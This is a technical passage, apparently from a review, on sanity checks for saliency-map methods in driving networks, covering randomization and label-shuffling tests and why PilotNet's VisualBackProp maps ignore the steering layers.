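Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this using a network with a single convolutional layer. The network applies one small filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are switched on. In a uniform area, the nearby units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same score. The scores change at edges because the pattern of active units changes there.

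A filter with random weights can still produce a gradient map that marks the border of a lane line. In a simple example, a row of pixels crosses a lane line, with three painted pixels of brightness 9 between stretches of asphalt of brightness 2. The filter's random weights are −0.6 for the left neighbour, 0.1 for the pixel itself and 0.7 for the right neighbour. The weighted sum is 0.4 on plain asphalt and 1.8 in the middle of the paint, so the units there are on. Only the two units on either side of the line's right-hand border are off, with sums of −3.1 and −3.8. The gradient of the units' summed output is therefore 0.2 everywhere except at four pixels around that border, where it is 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and −0.5.

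This network has learned nothing, but its map marks the side of a lane line. A different random filter would give different scores, so the plain gradient can still pass the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks. Still, a driving network's map could look convincing even if the network has learned nothing, because lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all edges and also what people expect a good driver to look at. This is a reason to test PilotNet's VisualBackProp maps.

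### The same picture with a different ranking

On Inception v3, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after many blocks had random weights. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that these maps resembled the originals, but the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

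A linear network with four input pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. Gradient times input scores each pixel by multiplying its value by its weight.

| Pixel | Value | Trained weight | Trained score | Random weight | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
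| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

With absolute values, pixels 1 and 2 tie for last place in both maps, while pixels 3 and 4 swap the top two places. If rank 1 is the lowest and tied pixels share their average rank, the ranks of pixels 1 to 4 are (1.5, 1.5, 4, 3) and (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4), and their correlation is 0.78. With signed scores, pixel 3 drops to the bottom of the random map, whose ranks become (2.5, 2.5, 1, 4), and the correlation is −0.33. If the output were PilotNet's 1/r, pixel 3 would change from the main evidence for steering right to evidence for steering left, but heatmaps of absolute scores would show the same two bright pixels.

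The 0.78 is the lowest absolute correlation this image can produce, unless a random weight is exactly zero or there is an exact tie. The black pixels come last whatever the weights are, so the other two can only keep their order, which gives 1, or swap, which gives 0.78. Signed correlations avoid this problem. If positive and negative random weights are equally likely, the signed correlation averages zero over many draws, because reversing all the signs reverses the ranking.

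The problem gets worse as more of the image is black. If a share z of a large image is black and the remaining pixels fall in random order, the expected correlation of absolute values is 3z/(3z + (1 − z)²). This is 0.86 when half the image is black and 0.98 when four fifths of it is, a typical proportion for an image of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues found the same thing by experiment when they multiplied a fixed image by pairs of random vectors.

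A daytime camera frame has few completely black pixels, so the effect should be weaker there than on digits, but a night-time frame is more like a digit image. The effect also depends on how the software scales pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, black pixels get a score of zero. If they run from −1 to 1, mid-grey pixels get a score of zero instead, and a grey road surface may almost vanish from the map for reasons unrelated to the network.

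Researchers have tried to improve both the saliency methods and the comparison used to test them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that much less of the original object remains in the map after randomization. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which relevance travels back through the network, which can distinguish a trained classifier from a randomized one even when their heatmaps look alike. For steering networks, a simpler precaution is to keep the signs of the attribution values.

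### Training on shuffled labels

The data randomization test compares two trained networks, rather than involving a network with random weights, which nobody would use in practice. The experimenter trains one network on the original labels and another of the same design on labels that have been shuffled once, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. The shuffled labels have no relation to the pictures, so the second network can fit them only by memorizing each picture's label. The experimenter then uses both networks to compute maps for the same test images.

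Adebayo and colleagues ran the label-randomization test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained each network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled training labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Both checks matter, because maps from a network that had failed to memorize the labels would reflect only failed training.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an analyst could mistake these last maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had learned no useful connection between a digit's shape and its label.

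*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) inspired the test by showing that image classifiers can fit completely random labels. They can do so because the labels stay the same on every pass through the data. When *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reshuffles the labels on every pass, accuracy on them stays near chance. An experimenter therefore has to shuffle the labels once and save them.

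Both tests remain in use. Sarpong and Commey include them in their checklist as necessary but not sufficient, though *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

### Object detectors

An object detector resembles a driving network more than a digit classifier does, because it has to locate things in a complicated scene. Its outputs also include box coordinates, which are continuous numbers like the coordinates of a waypoint. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. These were Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each map explained either the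 class of a detected object or one coordinate of its box.

For the weight test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used 15 randomly chosen COCO images and randomized the weights from the last layers backwards. They checked the maps from the fully randomized detectors for six features. A map lost a point for each of these: looking like the output of an edge detector, highlighting only the object in question, and containing artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained a point for each of these: spreading over several objects, a change in texture, and a change in the range of values. The absence of a feature had the opposite effect on the score. Any map with at least one positive feature got a further point, so the maximum was 7. The table shows the scores, which SmoothGrad did not change.

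| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The detector affected the results more than the method did, as Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude, although the method clearly mattered too on Faster R-CNN. Part of the difference arises because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Its high score for "guided backpropagation" is therefore a score for the plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The same would happen on a driving network without ReLU units, so an engineer should check how a method behaves on their own network before relying on published results.

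The scores depend on visual judgement and don't measure only how much a map changed. A map loses a point for showing a checkerboard, even if the map before randomization looked nothing like it. On Faster R-CNN, the checkerboards kept SSIM high even as the pattern moved across the image. The paper also contradicts itself on the weight test. Its results section says that every method passes, but its conclusion says that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights and that Faster R-CNN's checkerboards persist as the weights are randomized.

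Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the shuffled-label test on only one detector, a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris. They gave the objects random classes, added random noise to the box coordinates, and trained the detector until its mean average precision, a standard detection score, reached 80% on the training images. The maps were smoother and less sharp than those of the detector trained on true labels, and the researchers judged that every method passed. But for some classes, the maps differed only in texture and in the strength of the scores. The researchers did not run this test on EfficientDet-D0, so only the weight test supports the paper's statement that EfficientDet-D0 passes both.

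In the printed examples, the highest scores of the two SSD networks differ by roughly thirteen orders of magnitude. The software stretches each heatmap to the full colour range, so both look bright even though the scores in one are negligible.

Neither dataset was a road dataset. The study makes it more plausible that the network's design affects the test results for driving networks too, but it doesn't show whether any particular saliency method passes for steering or planning.

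### The weight test on a steering network

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) ran the cascading weight test, but not the shuffled-label test, on a steering network. The network was apparently the one Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues describe in *C-DFF* (2026), a small relative of PilotNet with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes a 200-by-66-pixel image and outputs one steering angle.

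Safaei and colleagues use gradients to alter the image until the steering output moves by about 0.1, while trying to keep the alteration small. Their map shows how much each pixel had to change. As they randomized the network's weights from the output inwards, the map's rank correlation with the original fell from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.44 partway through, and was 0.56 once all the weights were random.

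The map clearly depends on the trained weights, but a correlation of 0.56 with a network that has learned nothing is high. Safaei and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to the known sensitivity of gradient-based methods to the layout of the input. Their procedure may also contribute, because one term in the calculation rewards a smoother altered image and so favours changes at edges, even if those edges don't affect the network's output. The map records only the size of each change, so it can't be used to check whether the correlation would have been much lower with signed scores.

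Even without randomization, this method doesn't reproduce its maps exactly. When Safaei and colleagues restarted the calculation from slightly noisy copies of six images, the steering maps had an average rank correlation of 0.82. The drop to 0.56 is therefore less impressive than it would be if the maps had matched perfectly without randomization.

The tests also covered two parts of YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and the lane lines. With random weights, its saliency maps became nearly constant, so their values had no meaningful ranking to correlate with that of the original maps.

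### Choosing the output and the comparison

The experimenter has to use the same target scalar before and after randomization. For PilotNet it can be 1/r, and for a planner it can be one waypoint coordinate, such as the sideways position two seconds ahead. If a planner selects among several candidate paths, the experimenter should compute the map for the same candidate both times. Otherwise the map may change only because the randomized planner selected another path.

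Yang and colleagues measure how far a planned path moves when part of the input is removed. For a randomized network, this distance must be measured from that network's own path for the full image, because almost any input will give a path far from the trained network's. *What Do They See?* (2026) studies a driving model that samples several paths at random, and measures both the average shift along the path and the shift of its end point. Fixing the random seed for such a planner helps avoid mistaking sampling noise for an effect of the weights.

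A transformer such as PlanT computes its attention weights before the final layer turns the result into waypoints. Randomizing only that final layer therefore can't change the attention map, although it can change the planned path completely. The test is informative for attention only if it randomizes the transformer layers.

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) is a useful guide for networks with many continuous outputs. The researchers explain forecasts by Aurora, a weather model that predicts quantities such as temperature and humidity over the whole globe. They first reduce the forecast to one number, such as the average humidity in a box over the Alps at a given air pressure, which is equivalent to choosing one coordinate of a planned path. They then randomize Aurora's weights from the output end back to the input end and compute maps with the gradient, integrated gradients,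 RISE and ViT-CX, a method for image transformers.

Koprolin and colleagues fully randomized the network's weights for three forecasts, using five sets of random weights each, which made 15 runs per method. The maps from integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-CX became nearly constant in all 15 runs, and the gradient maps did in 10. Because correlations with a constant map are not meaningful, they also report an energy ratio, which is the strength of the spatial pattern after randomization divided by its strength before. The average ratios were between about 0.00006 and 0.0007, so almost nothing remained of the original patterns.

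Rank correlation misses changes in the size of the scores, while the energy ratio misses changes in their order. If randomization makes every score ten thousand times smaller but leaves the order intact, the rank correlation is still 1 and the rescaled heatmap looks the same, but the energy ratio is close to zero. A method that traces edges could therefore get an excellent energy ratio while still highlighting the same edges. On the steering network, an engineer should report both measures and treat a map as changed in content only if its ranking changes too. If the map is constant, the safest conclusion to report is that the randomized network hardly responded to the input. Keeping the new weights at roughly the scale of the trained ones makes a constant map less likely.

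Driving images also need their own baseline for similarity. The correlation between a map and random noise is near zero, which is too low a baseline because two frames from the same camera nearly always have road at the bottom and sky at the top. A better baseline is the similarity between the trained network's maps for two unrelated frames. If the randomized network's map resembles the original more than that, it probably retains details of the particular image. For noisy methods, the upper limit is the similarity between two runs on the same frame, such as the 0.82 from the steering network.

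With PlanT, one can rank objects instead of pixels, but a single scene is then weak evidence. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and 5 of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the original. About 4% of five-object scenes would therefore look almost unchanged by chance, so the test needs many scenes and several sets of random weights.

### Shuffling steering labels

The label test is harder to transfer to steering networks, because they can output a constant instead of memorizing the shuffled labels. Most are trained to minimize the squared difference between the output and the label. If the network always outputs the same number c, its average error is Var(y) + (c − ȳ)², where y is the steering label and ȳ its mean. The error is smallest, at Var(y), when c is the mean. After shuffling, the image contains no information about its label, so no general rule can do better on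 new images. The network can reduce its training error below Var(y) only by memorizing individual frames, and it may never do so.

Even with the true labels, a network can learn to ignore the image. *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a small car whose network, trained with squared error, gave the same command for any image, straight ahead and slightly to the right. This is more likely with driving data because most steering angles are small. In the dataset of *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), more than 90% of them lie within ten degrees of straight ahead. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, since the best constant is then the median, which is usually close to zero as well.

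Passing the label test is less informative when the network gives the same output for every image. The correct map for such a network is empty, so a method that still highlights the road has failed. But a method whose map disappears, as a gradient map would, passes without showing how it treats a network that has memorized false labels.

A steering network can meet the 95% rule from the classifiers without memorizing anything if an output counts as correct when it is close enough. Suppose 96 of 100 training frames have a steering value of 0, two have 0.5 and two have −0.5. A network that always outputs 0 is right on 96% of them. A better measure is R² = 1 − MSE/Var(y) on the training frames, where MSE is the mean squared error. Here both the MSE and the variance are 0.01, so R² is 0, as it should be for a network that has memorized nothing. Requiring an R² of at least 0.95 would be a reasonable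 counterpart to the 95% rule, although it isn't an established standard. In this example, the network would need an MSE of 0.0005 or less.

Several changes make memorization easier:

- **Balance the steering values.** *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) sorts frames into eight ranges of steering angle and repeats frames from the rarer ranges until all eight are equally large. For the label test, the shuffling has to come first. Otherwise copies of one frame get different labels, and the best output for that frame is their average.
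- **Use fewer frames.** *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) estimates that a fully connected network needs about 190,000 adjustable dimensions to memorize 50,000 shuffled digit labels, against 750 to learn the true ones. The original PilotNet, with its 250,000 or so parameters, may be too small to memorize a large driving dataset. The comparison network with true labels should train on the same smaller set.
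- **Make similar images easier to tell apart.** *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) trains small networks with squared error to output random numbers for MNIST digits. They fit the original images poorly, but a two-layer network succeeded after the experimenters added slight noise to the pixels. For a driving test, the noise should stay fixed for each frame and be the same for both networks.
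- **Turn off image augmentation.** *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that most work on random labels left out the random crops and flips common in practical training. Driving software has a further complication. If it shifts an image sideways and corrects the steering label to match, it creates a true relation between image and label again.

Shuffling labels can fail to randomize them when the training images are video frames rather than separate photographs, because consecutive frames look almost the same and have almost the same steering value. Suppose four consecutive frames have the labels 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and the shuffle changes them to 0.11, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.12. No label has changed by more than 0.01, so the network still learns to steer properly and a faithful map should hardly change. An experimenter who believed that the labels were random would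 wrongly conclude that the saliency method had failed the test. Software that reads a video in order and shuffles only within a small buffer can easily produce labels like these.

The shuffle should therefore cover the whole dataset, across different drives, and the correlation between old and new labels should be close to zero. A few frames should still be free to keep their old steering value by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that, for classifiers, a shuffled label still carries information about an image if the image can never receive its true label. Similarly, if every frame had to get a very different steering value, a driving network could learn that pictures of left turns never have left-turn labels.

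Shuffling labels frame by frame also gives near-identical images unrelated labels, which are hard to memorize. One alternative is to swap the steering records of whole clips, so that the frames of one drive get the steering sequence of another. Neighbouring frames then keep similar labels, and the network can fit them by recognizing the place. But two clips of straight motorway have nearly the same steering record, so swapping them changes little, and the correlation check is still necessary.

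When shuffling a planner's training labels, the experimenter should reassign whole paths to different scenes, because shuffling the waypoints separately would produce routes that no car could drive. Planners such as UniAD also learn from labels for other vehicles and for the road map. If only the paths are shuffled, the network still learns to detect real cars, and a saliency map that marks those cars may partly reflect that training. Shuffling only the paths shows whether the saliency map depends on the link between scene and plan. To remove everything the planner has learned about the scene, the experimenter has to randomize the other labels too and start from untrained weights.

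## Do NVIDIA's PilotNet maps depend on the steering output?

PilotNet's saliency maps depend on the steering output only indirectly. NVIDIA's engineers built VisualBackProp as a debugging tool for PilotNet, and it became the best-known saliency method designed for driving. It computes a map from the convolutional layers alone, without using the steering value or the fully connected layers that produce it. Replacing the weights in those fully connected layers with random numbers would make the steering meaningless but leave the map unchanged.

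### From feature maps to a heatmap

The first three of PilotNet's five convolutional layers move 5×5 filters across their input two positions at a time, and the last two move 3×3 filters one position at a time. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that record how strongly the filter responded at each position. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combine these grids as follows:

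1. Run the network on the image and keep each convolutional layer's feature maps, after the ReLU units have set negative values to zero.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, leaving one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the averaged map one layer closer to the image. This step reuses the filter size and step length of the original layer but sets every weight to 1 and every bias to 0, so each value spreads evenly over the area that produced it.
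4. Multiply the two maps position by position.
5. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until it reaches the size of the image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The deep maps are coarse but should contain mostly relevant information, while the shallow maps are sharp but cluttered. Multiplying them keeps the sharp detail only where the deeper layers also responded. In NetSVF, a steering network from the same paper with ten convolutional layers, each of the deepest maps is a single row of 17 positions, which can separate left from right but not near from far. All the vertical detail in the heatmap therefore comes from earlier layers.

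For example, suppose each layer has one feature map, and the deepest map has the values 4, 0 and 1 from left to right. Each value covers two positions in the earlier map, so the deepest map is enlarged to 4, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the earlier map is 0, 3, 5, 1, 2, 2, the product is 0, 12, 0, 0, 2, 2. The strong response of 5 disappears because the deeper map is 0 there. A lane line on the left, with a score of 12, now looks six times as important as a kerb on the right, with a score of 2.

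The steering layers take the three deepest values as their input. One network might multiply the left value by 0.1 and ignore the others, giving an output of 0.4. Another might multiply the right value by 0.1 and ignore the others, giving 0.1. The first steers by the lane line and the second by the kerb, but VisualBackProp gives both networks the same map.

### Randomizing the steering layers

The first three steps of the parameter randomization test would change only PilotNet's three fully connected layers. They would therefore leave the VisualBackProp map unchanged, with a rank correlation and an SSIM of 1, for any image and any choice of random weights. This is a deduction from the published algorithm, and Bojarski and colleagues report no such experiment.

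Based on the layer sizes given for NetSVF, the fully connected layers that compute steering contain about 2.75 million of the network's 3.26 million weights, or roughly 85%. Randomizing all the weights in these layers would not change the map.

Reversing the sign of the output, so that the car steers left where it used to steer right, also leaves the map unchanged. So does setting the final weights to zero, which makes the car always drive straight ahead, even though the correct map would then be empty.

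By 2020, PilotNet produced seven trajectories for different manoeuvres, such as staying in the lane, changing lanes or taking an exit. Bojarski and colleagues gave each manoeuvre its own copy of the later fully connected layers but still computed the saliency map from the earlier layers that all seven share, so every manoeuvre has the same map. Staying in the lane and taking an exit surely depend on different parts of the road at least some of the time, but the map can't show which parts matter for which manoeuvre.

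Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) raise the same objection in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*. They trained an electric wheelchair to drive around a course and stop at a stop sign, and they doubt that a method that ignores the fully connected layers shows what contributes to the output. Their modified version also carries activations back through those layers, along the strongest 10% of connections. In the one image they show, this narrowed the highlighting on a shelf to its upper right, where there were some distinctively coloured objects. They judged the new map by how natural it looked, so it may not be more faithful, but it can change when the steering weights do.

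Researchers still use the original method to compare networks that differ mainly after the convolutional layers. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) study lane-keeping networks with the same convolutional design but different recurrent parts, which combine information over time and output the steering angle. They add noise to the camera images and use SSIM to compare the maps before and after. The maps from one recurrent design change least, which they interpret as a sign of more robust attention. But VisualBackProp doesn't use the recurrent part, so that part can affect the maps only through training. The comparison therefore measures how stable the convolutional layers are after training with each recurrent part, which may differ from how stable the steering is. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*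 (2024) more accurately describes a similar comparison as a test of the networks' "ConvNet heads".

### What the map does depend on

Training adjusts the convolutional layers to reduce steering error, so the map does reflect what the network learned about steering. Bojarski and colleagues published maps of one road image at six stages of NetSVF's training, and the highlighting gradually concentrated on the lane markings. Their maps also omit some horizontal road markings, which a plain edge detector would probably include.

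*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) compares maps from two networks, one trained on real steering angles and one on random angles. Only the first network's map highlighted the edge of the road. The comparison is an informal data randomization test on a single image, and the paper doesn't report whether the second network memorized its random angles. The result is compatible with the deduction above because training on different labels changes the convolutional layers too.

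The main argument for VisualBackProp is that training encourages the convolutional layers to discard information irrelevant to steering, so the features that remain in the last convolutional layer probably matter. This is plausible for the network's driving as a whole but less convincing for a single frame, because a feature that helps on some roads may be irrelevant in that frame, and the fully connected layers can still discard it. Bojarski and colleagues themselves noted when they introduced PilotNet that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer.

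### The theoretical defence

The VisualBackProp paper also defends the method mathematically. Bojarski and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as a network of pipes, in which the value of a pixel X flows along many paths to the last convolutional layer. Each connection e has a weight wₑ and leads to a neuron with activation aₑ and bias bₑ. If γ(X) is the pixel's value, they define its contribution as

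φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ (over paths) Π (along the path) wₑaₑ/(aₑ + bₑ).

They then prove that VisualBackProp computes c · γ(X) · Σ Π aₑ, where c is the same for every pixel.

The paths end at the last convolutional layer, so the theorem doesn't resolve the objection about steering. Even a perfect calculation of φ would measure only what a pixel contributes to the feature maps, some of which may not affect the steering output.

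There is also a problem within the convolutional layers, because the second formula omits the first formula's weights wₑ. Suppose two pixels, each with a value of 1, feed a single neuron through weights of 2 and −1, with no bias. The neuron's activation is 1, and the pixels' contributions are 2 and −1. VisualBackProp gives both pixels the same score, although one raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference between the formulas is small when the filters are small, since each pixel then has few paths, but in this example each pixel has only one. They suggest that the two formulas might still rank pixels in nearly the same order, but leave this question to future work.

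NVIDIA's other evidence is that VisualBackProp's maps look very similar to those from layer-wise relevance propagation. VisualBackProp is faster, taking 2.0 milliseconds per map against 24.6, which matters for a display inside a moving car. But the similarity is poor evidence that the maps depend on the steering layers, because the two methods may share a flaw. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that send scores backwards through a network under modified rules, including layer-wise relevance propagation. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the maps were independent of the later layers' parameters. Layer-wise relevance propagation has several variants, so this finding may not apply to the one NVIDIA used.

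### The pixel-shift test

The best evidence for the PilotNet maps comes from an experiment that measured the steering output. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) divided each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part contained every pixel whose score exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin, a width they chose by experiment. They then shifted the salient part, the background or the whole image sideways by various distances and recorded the median change in the steering output, 1/r, over 200 images.

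Shifting the salient part of an image changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. When the two parts conflicted, the steering mostly followed the salient one. This is good evidence that the marked area contains most of what PilotNet uses to steer. In their survey, Tampuu and colleagues call VisualBackProp a heuristic but accept the experiment as confirmation that the highlighted regions are relevant. That is a fair conclusion, but the regions may have been very large.

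Early versions of PilotNet took images of 209 by 65 pixels. If the 30-pixel margin applies at that resolution and extends equally in every direction, including diagonally, a single marked pixel near the centre grows into a block of 61 by 61 pixels, which covers 27% of the image and almost its full height. Two such blocks, one for each side of the lane, could cover more than half the image. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much background remained, and they didn't shift a random mask of equal area for comparison.

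They also did not compare VisualBackProp with an edge detector. An edge detector would mark lane lines and kerbs too, so with a 30-pixel margin its output would probably include most of the image features that determine the steering. VisualBackProp may well be better at leaving out a crosswalk, but the wide margin can add the crosswalk back to the salient part if it lies near a lane line.

The experiment also cannot test the ranking within the marked area, because it moves the whole area together. Suppose a parked car has a score of 0.9, the kerb beside it has 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3. Swapping the two scores would leave the marked area and the result unchanged, but an engineer would draw the opposite conclusion about which of them influenced the steering more.

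Some of the images were unlike anything in PilotNet's training data. NVIDIA had trained the network on images with every pixel shifted left or right by the same amount, paired with corrected steering, to teach it to recover when the car points in the wrong direction. Shifting the whole image therefore resembles training, but shifting only part of it creates breaks in the picture along the edge of the mask. These breaks probably don't explain the main result, because they run along the same boundary whichever part moves, and moving the background had little effect.

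A median over 200 images can also hide many failures. If the map missed the real cue in 60 images, and moving the salient part of those images did not change the steering output, the median would still come from the other 140. Those 60 might be the images in which the network relied on a shortcut.

The test would be more informative with a narrower margin and with comparison masks of the same area, such as an edge map or the saliency map of an unrelated frame. Shifting the top-scoring tenth of the pixels separately from the next tenth would test the ranking. An engineer should also repeat the experiment whenever the steering layers change, because the maps would stay the same even if the network began to rely on something else.

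A method can do well on tests of this kind even if its maps are largely independent of the network's weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backpropagation methods essentially align with the input. This would explain why people find them easy to interpret, why they do well when experimenters cover the marked parts, and why randomizing the weights has little effect on them. The argument isn't specific to driving, but PilotNet's maps could also do well on these tests while depending little on the weights.

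### A shortcut that NVIDIA found another way

In 2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in NVIDIA's simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator warped recorded video to show the view from a slightly different position, which distorted upright objects such as lampposts. The training images contained the same distortions, and the networks had learned to use them to follow the path of the original human driver.

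Bojarski and colleagues became suspicious when networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in simulation. To measure how far the networks reproduced the human driver's position, they recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A sound network should drive in the same position in simulations of both recordings, which they scored as 0%. A network that reproduced the driver's offsets would score 100%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%, while networks trained on the centre of the lane scored below 5%.

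They don't credit saliency maps with any part in the discovery. The maps might still have worked, and the same report recommends visualization as one way to find hidden bugs. But some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see, and a heatmap that highlighted lane lines and lampposts might not have worried anyone.

### Failure and novelty detectors

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its VisualBackProp map. They used a weakly trained PilotNet because an accurate one would produce too few failures for the second network to learn from. The table shows the share of unsafe frames (steering error above five degrees) that the second network detected when given the maps and when given the original camera images instead.

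| Steering wheel angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30°–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60°–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest turns. Mohseni and colleagues don't give false alarm rates for these figures, and a predictor that flagged every frame would catch 100%.

Chen and colleagues used VisualBackProp maps to recognize unfamiliar scenes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on maps of real roads. For new road images, the reconstructed maps had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.7 with the originals. For images from an indoor track for model cars, the average was close to zero, and the detector classed all of them as novel. When similarity was measured by mean squared error, maps separated the two datasets better than camera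 images did. But Chen and colleagues didn't test simpler ways of removing clutter, such as an edge detector, and an indoor track is easy to distinguish from a real road.

A later failure predictor, ThirdEye, uses heatmaps from other explanation methods. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) warns that computing such heatmaps while driving takes a lot of processing time. This is less of a problem for a method as fast as VisualBackProp.

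These detectors can be useful even if the maps are unfaithful. A failure predictor learns any pattern that tends to accompany steering errors, and a faint or scattered map may just mean that the road is blurred. Suppose two PilotNets have the same convolutional layers but different steering layers. Their maps would be identical but their errors would differ, and Mohseni and colleagues could train a separate predictor for each network on the same maps. Both predictors might work well, although the maps can't show why one network made a mistake and the other didn't.

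## What does passing or failing a randomization test prove?

Randomizing PilotNet's steering layers can't change VisualBackProp's maps because of how the algorithm computes them. Most randomization results are harder to interpret. The experimenter has to decide what a similarity score between two maps means, and nearly all the evidence on how to do that comes from image classifiers.

### What follows from each result

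A failed test counts against a method only if three things are true:

- The trained network and the randomized one rely on different parts of the image.
- A faithful method gives different maps to networks that rely on different parts.
- The similarity measure registers the difference.

If all three hold and the maps are still similar, the method is unfaithful on that network. Nobody seriously disputes that faithful maps must differ when the networks rely on different things. The published objections are that randomization may preserve much of what the network relies on, and that the usual similarity measures can be misleading.

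Passing proves much less than failing, because a map can change completely when the weights are randomized and be wrong both times. Suppose a program adds up all of a network's weights, uses the total to seed a random number generator, and overlays the resulting noise on the image. The same network always gets the same map, and almost any change to the weights produces an unrelated one. This program would do extremely well on the test even though its maps are useless.

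The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023), however, counts passing it as further support for its own method's accuracy. It tests the method on 50,000 images with the classifier VGG-19 and finds that the rank correlation falls as more layers receive random weights. This result supports the method's accuracy only a little. If four of ten candidate methods are faithful and two of the other six ignore the weights, the test eliminates those two, and the share of faithful methods rises from 40% to 50%.

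### Why noise scores so well

Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that the problem with noise is built into SSIM. For two patches A and B at the same position in two maps, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Their theorem fixes the means and assumes that the covariance isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

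For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the SSIM constant C₂ is usually 0.0009. If two patches each have a variance of 0.04, their SSIM is at most about 0.01 when they are uncorrelated, and 0.51 when they have the same mean and a correlation of 0.5. Since low similarity counts as success, pure noise scores better than a map that keeps half of its pattern, even if a faithful map should keep that much.

Noise in a real method's maps can improve its score on a randomization test. Suppose the meaningful part of a map correlates at 0.8 before and after randomization. Adding independent noise of equal variance to both maps lowers the correlation to 0.4, even though it makes the method worse. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and that gradient times input inherits this. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are affected less because they average gradients. An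 experimenter can detect this noise by comparing gradients on slightly altered copies of a frame, but not by rerunning the same frame, which gives the same gradient each time.

### How much a faithful map should change

In the early steps of the usual test, the lower layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomized.

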